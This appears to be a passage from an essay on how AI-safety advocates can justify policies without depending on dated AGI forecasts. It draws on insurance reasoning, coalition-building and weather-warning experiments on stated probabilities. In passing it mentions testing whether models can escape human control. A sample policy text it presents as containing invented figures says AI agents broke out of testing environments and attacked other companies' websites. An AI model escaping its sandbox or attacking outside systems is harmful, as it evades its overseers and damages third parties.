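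People sometimes accept this reasoning after a false alarm. In 1976 the authorities evacuated the area around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, but the eruption they feared never came. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, later assessments found the evacuation justified, whereas the failure to warn people before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Ontake in Japan drew lasting criticism. Ord also uses a volcano to explain why officials can't choose the forecast they like best. A mayor told there is a 20% chance of an eruption next year can't plan as if there will be none just because experts also find that outcome credible.

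The insurance argument has a bad reputation when the probability is tiny. One commenter on Soares (2025), *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, warned that people often hear they should worry about something very unlikely because it would be so terrible, and have learned to ignore such claims. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book on AI and extinction with Eliezer Yudkowsky, agreed that such arguments do a lot of damage. He thinks people who believe the danger is substantial should say so. Someone who puts the chance at 10% weakens their case by saying "even if the chance is tiny".

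### Benefits that don't depend on future AI

Some measures would be worth their cost even if AI never improved again. To make this present-harm argument, supporters have to show that today's AI does damage, that the measure reduces it, and that the saving exceeds the cost. The argument doesn't depend on any forecast. It would fail if the harm were small, or if something cheaper, such as a larger police unit for cybercrime, could prevent the same harm.

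Present benefits help justify a safeguard even when they cover only part of its cost. Suppose a testing institute costs $50 million a year and, as in the earlier examples, human-level AI would have a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster that the institute would prevent. The institute would then be worth $5 billion in the year such AI arrived, so its budget is justified in any year with at least a 1% chance of arrival. If its tests also prevent $30 million of cybercrime a year, only $20 million is left to justify, and a 0.4% chance is enough.

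Legislators who fund an institute to fight cybercrime may expect it to spend its time on cybercrime, and could reasonably tell it to stop testing whether models can escape human control. Supporters who care most about that danger therefore need to make testing for it one of the institute's legal duties from the start, even if cybercrime wins them more votes.

### Agreement among people with different reasons

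People can support the same rule without agreeing on why. Sunstein (1995) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that courts and democracies depend on this. For instance, judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment may still agree on a sentence. When people can't settle an abstract question, they move to a more specific one and agree on that.

Stix and Maas argue that people who worry mainly about AI's present harms and people who worry about much more advanced systems can agree on policies without settling their dispute. They think such agreements suit cases where the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. The dispute over AI timelines fits this description well. The Senate's vote against a ban on state AI laws is a good example of such an agreement, since senators didn't need any view on AGI to object to the ban.

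Some historical evidence suggests that unity helps, but it is limited. Stix and Maas contrast the nanotechnology researchers of the early 2000s, whose public quarrels may have reduced their political influence, with the scientists who campaigned against missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. But three or four cases can't show that unity caused the success, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

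A coalition with mixed motives can survive a missed forecast only if it would have a majority without the people who joined because of the forecast. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators vote for a testing law, 15 of them because they expect AGI by 2027. If all 15 change sides after an uneventful year, 55 legislators will want to repeal the law. If only five had joined for that reason, the law would keep its majority. Supporters can also disagree about details that the agreement left open. For example, an inspectorate with ten staff has to choose whether to examine hiring software or models that might copy themselves, which means deciding which danger matters more.

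### Clark's test of regret

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sorted policies by whether they would still be worthwhile if his own short timeline proved wrong. In *Import AI 405*, published in March 2025, he listed "no regret" actions that would help whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040 (Clark, 2025). He wanted more independent organisations that test AI, government monitoring of its effects on the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and better security at the leading developers.

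Other actions made sense to him mainly if powerful AI was close. One was extreme security, which would be unpleasant for a developer's staff and slow their work, so companies might later abandon it. Another was mandatory outside testing before release, which he thought would be extremely costly and could provoke a backlash like the one against California's SB 1047. The third was loudly demonstrating particular misuses of AI. If those misuses never happened, the people who had warned of them would look like alarmists, and the public would take later risks less seriously.

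Security and testing appear among the cheap policies and, in stricter forms, among the expensive ones, so the two groups differ mostly in how much the policies cost and how hard they are to reverse. Mandatory tests limited to a few large developers might be cheap enough to justify on any timeline. Clark also had an interest in the tests, since his own company would have to undergo them.

But he wrote that the cheap policies would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026 or in 2027. Measures that are easy to defend after a missed date may therefore be too weak if the forecast turns out to be right.

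### Do stated probabilities preserve trust?

Insurance arguments depend on probabilities, and advocates may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people ignore them. The road-salting experiment mentioned earlier tested this. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) found that adding a probability to a forecast improved people's decisions and their compliance with advice. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details.

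LeClerc analysed results from 354 of the 388 students recruited, leaving out those who seemed not to take the task seriously. Each student decided whether to salt the roads on 60 simulated nights. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was at least 20%. Most students saw advice from a computer, which recommended salting when the chance of frost reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Between 53% and 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms. Some students also saw the probability of frost.

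At the correct threshold of 20%, students who saw only the advice made choices with an expected cost of $1,050 a night. For those who also saw the probability, the expected cost was $991, nearly half of the way to the best possible figure of $920. They also followed the advice more often. Their average trust was 2.8 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.4 for the others, though that difference could be due to chance. Across all four thresholds, the difference in trust was smaller but statistically significant.

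Giving people the probability therefore worked better than slightly reducing false alarms, which made no significant difference. The experiment can't show how well a much more accurate adviser would have done, because more than half of the recommendations in every group were false alarms.

Explaining the reasons for the advice worked less well than giving the probability. In another of LeClerc's experiments, students learned either the arithmetic of the cost-loss rule or why following the advice would lead to better results in the long run. Neither explanation improved their decisions or raised their trust. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) also found little sign that an explanation could replace a probability.

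Bolton and Katok had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. When the precaution was expensive, most students who had no forecast for the round took the risk. In rounds where paying was the better choice, students paid 88% of the time if they saw the probability, 62% if they saw only a recommendation, and 82% if they saw both. False alarms made students less likely to abandon their usual choice later, especially when they had seen no probabilities.

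Legislators face a similar choice with an expensive AI safety measure, because most of them will do nothing unless something persuades them to act. But in the game, losses happened in half the rounds on average, and the students saw the result of every round. An AI catastrophe would be rare, and people might face the decision only once.

LeClerc also tested a rare event and got a very different result. On one night out of 60, the temperature might drop to 0°F (−18°C), and students could buy a special salt treatment that was worth its price if the chance was about 17% or more. One group saw the probability, another saw how much higher the odds were than on a typical winter night (such as 13.5 times), and a third saw only the expected temperature. The table shows how many in each group bought the treatment.

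| Chance of extreme cold | Worth buying? | Saw the probability | Saw the relative odds | Saw the temperature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no | 15% | 41% | 28% |
| 17% | yes | 17% | 65% | 38% |
| 24% | yes | 18% | 91% | 74% |
| 31% | yes | 29% | 91% | 83% |

Students who saw the probability apparently thought 24% or 31% was too low to bother about. Of the students who saw the relative odds, 41% made the opposite mistake and bought the treatment when it wasn't worth buying. Each figure in the table comes from only about 24 students, who each made a single decision, but the differences are too large to dismiss.

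For AI, this suggests that an advocate who cites only a "10% chance of catastrophe" may stay credible but fail to persuade anyone to act. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports that numerical probabilities help a broad range of people, not only the highly educated, but that the format has to suit the decision. An advocate could pair the probability with a recommendation and say how the probability has changed, for example that a panel's estimate has doubled in a year. Nobody has tested this format on legislators considering an AI law.

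### Confidence, caution and credibility

Some campaigners think that careful language can't produce urgent political action, and that overconfidence loses them credibility only with technical experts, who matter less than the public and policymakers. But the reaction to GPT-5 suggests that overconfidence can lose them credibility with policymakers too, since two White House officials were among those who declared the forecasts refuted.

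Soares makes a better case for speaking bluntly. He describes a dinner where his companions cautiously told an elected official that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was worried about AI improving itself and wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares thinks listeners notice, and become suspicious, when people hide their main concern behind a milder one.

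Soares applied this to SB 1047, which he described as roughly asking AI companies for annual safety reports. A friend who helped draft the bill thought a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares thought it was already so mild that politicians took it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admitted that the veto fitted both explanations. California's adoption of SB 53, a narrower law, a few months later fits the friend's explanation better.

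His other evidence is the response to his book. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it privately would not do so in public. So influential people may tolerate blunt warnings better than advocates fear, but these endorsements don't show that the warnings lead to legislation.

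Speaking bluntly about the danger doesn't require confidence about the date. None of the statements Soares recommends includes a year, although one, that AI is the listener's most likely cause of death, implies that the danger will come within the listener's lifetime. Another commenter pointed out that someone with more moderate views can be just as direct by saying that the threat is real and society should do more about it. This is compatible with Ord's advice that people who take long timelines seriously should avoid claims that would discredit them if AI came late.

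Marcus objects to warnings of imminent AGI for a different reason. He argues that they helped the companies building it by giving them free publicity, making them rich on a promise the companies had not kept, and convincing the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. In his view, the warnings also drew attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and sexual deepfakes. Landau-Taylor (2025) likewise argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the activists who wanted to slow AI have only accelerated it.

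Neither critic can show how much of the investment was due to the warnings, since the companies' own promises and product sales could also have attracted it. But the objection is serious even if Marcus is wrong that the forecasts were far too early, because if AGI is close, publicity that brought it closer did even more harm. Marcus, one of the best-known critics of short timelines, also makes the lead-time argument. He thinks society should work much harder on AI safety because even 10 to 20 years is not a lot of time.

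### What advocates lose by avoiding dates

A politician who hears that AI might become dangerous sometime in the next 30 years can easily leave the problem until after the next election. Advocates can restore some urgency by estimating how much delay adds to the risk. Ord gives a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, or roughly 4% a year. So if a safeguard takes two or three years to build, each year's delay raises the chance that it will come too late by about four percentage points. This is a reason to start now, but it will never motivate people as much as a date like 2027.

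People who avoid dates also risk making claims that nobody can test. They can partly fix this with the kind of reputational bets that Tetlock and colleagues recommend, for example on what AI will be able to do in 18 months or how many serious faults outside testers will find.

The greatest drawback of arguing without a date is that drastic measures become very hard to justify. With the figures used for the testing institute, a restriction costing $1 billion a year would need a 20% chance that human-level AI arrives that year. General warnings that AI is dangerous and the future uncertain can't establish a probability that high. Supporters of an immediate pause have to argue that the danger is near, and if they are right, omitting the date to protect their credibility would remove their best reason.

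### One justification, rewritten

In early 2025 Clark told Politico that powerful AI systems would be built in late 2026 or early 2027, in an interview quoted by Willison (2025). A campaigner could turn that forecast into a simple demand: "Powerful AI will arrive by early 2027, so Congress must require outside testing now." (Clark himself did not make this argument.) If early 2027 passed without such AI, the demand would have no support left. Here is a version that would last longer, with invented figures:

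> Congress should require outside testing of the most advanced AI models before their release. AI that matches top human experts has about a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and an 80% chance of ever arriving, but the tests are worth having even if it arrives later or never. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of their testing environments and attacked other companies' websites, and outside testers could find faults like these earlier. Training enough testers will take about three years, and a clear warning that expert-level AI is coming may not arrive that far ahead. The tests will cost $50 million a year. Congress should end them if two reviews in a row find that they have uncovered no serious fault that developers had missed, and an independent panel puts the chance of expert-level AI arriving within the next five years below 5%.

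If 2030 ended without such AI, the chance of it ever arriving would fall from 80% to 71%, and the rest of the justification would still hold. The 5% limit comes from the testing institute example, where a $50 million budget required a 1% chance of arrival each year. Both conditions would have to be met before Congress ended the tests, because either present faults or future danger alone could justify testing.

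This version also has weaknesses. Opponents will quote the admission that such AI will probably not exist in 2030, and some legislators will treat 30% the way the students treated the chance of extreme cold. Whoever appoints the panel could fill it with campaigners or company employees, who could keep its estimate on whichever side of 5% suits them. A company that expects an inspection may also fix its worst faults first, leaving the testers with nothing to find, so the reviewers would have to check what developers repaired just before the tests.

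Supporters of a pause in AI development could not use the same text. A less burdensome rule could deal with most present harms, so to justify a pause they would have to state a high probability of danger within the next year or two. They would also have to say in advance how low that probability must fall before they would let development resume.
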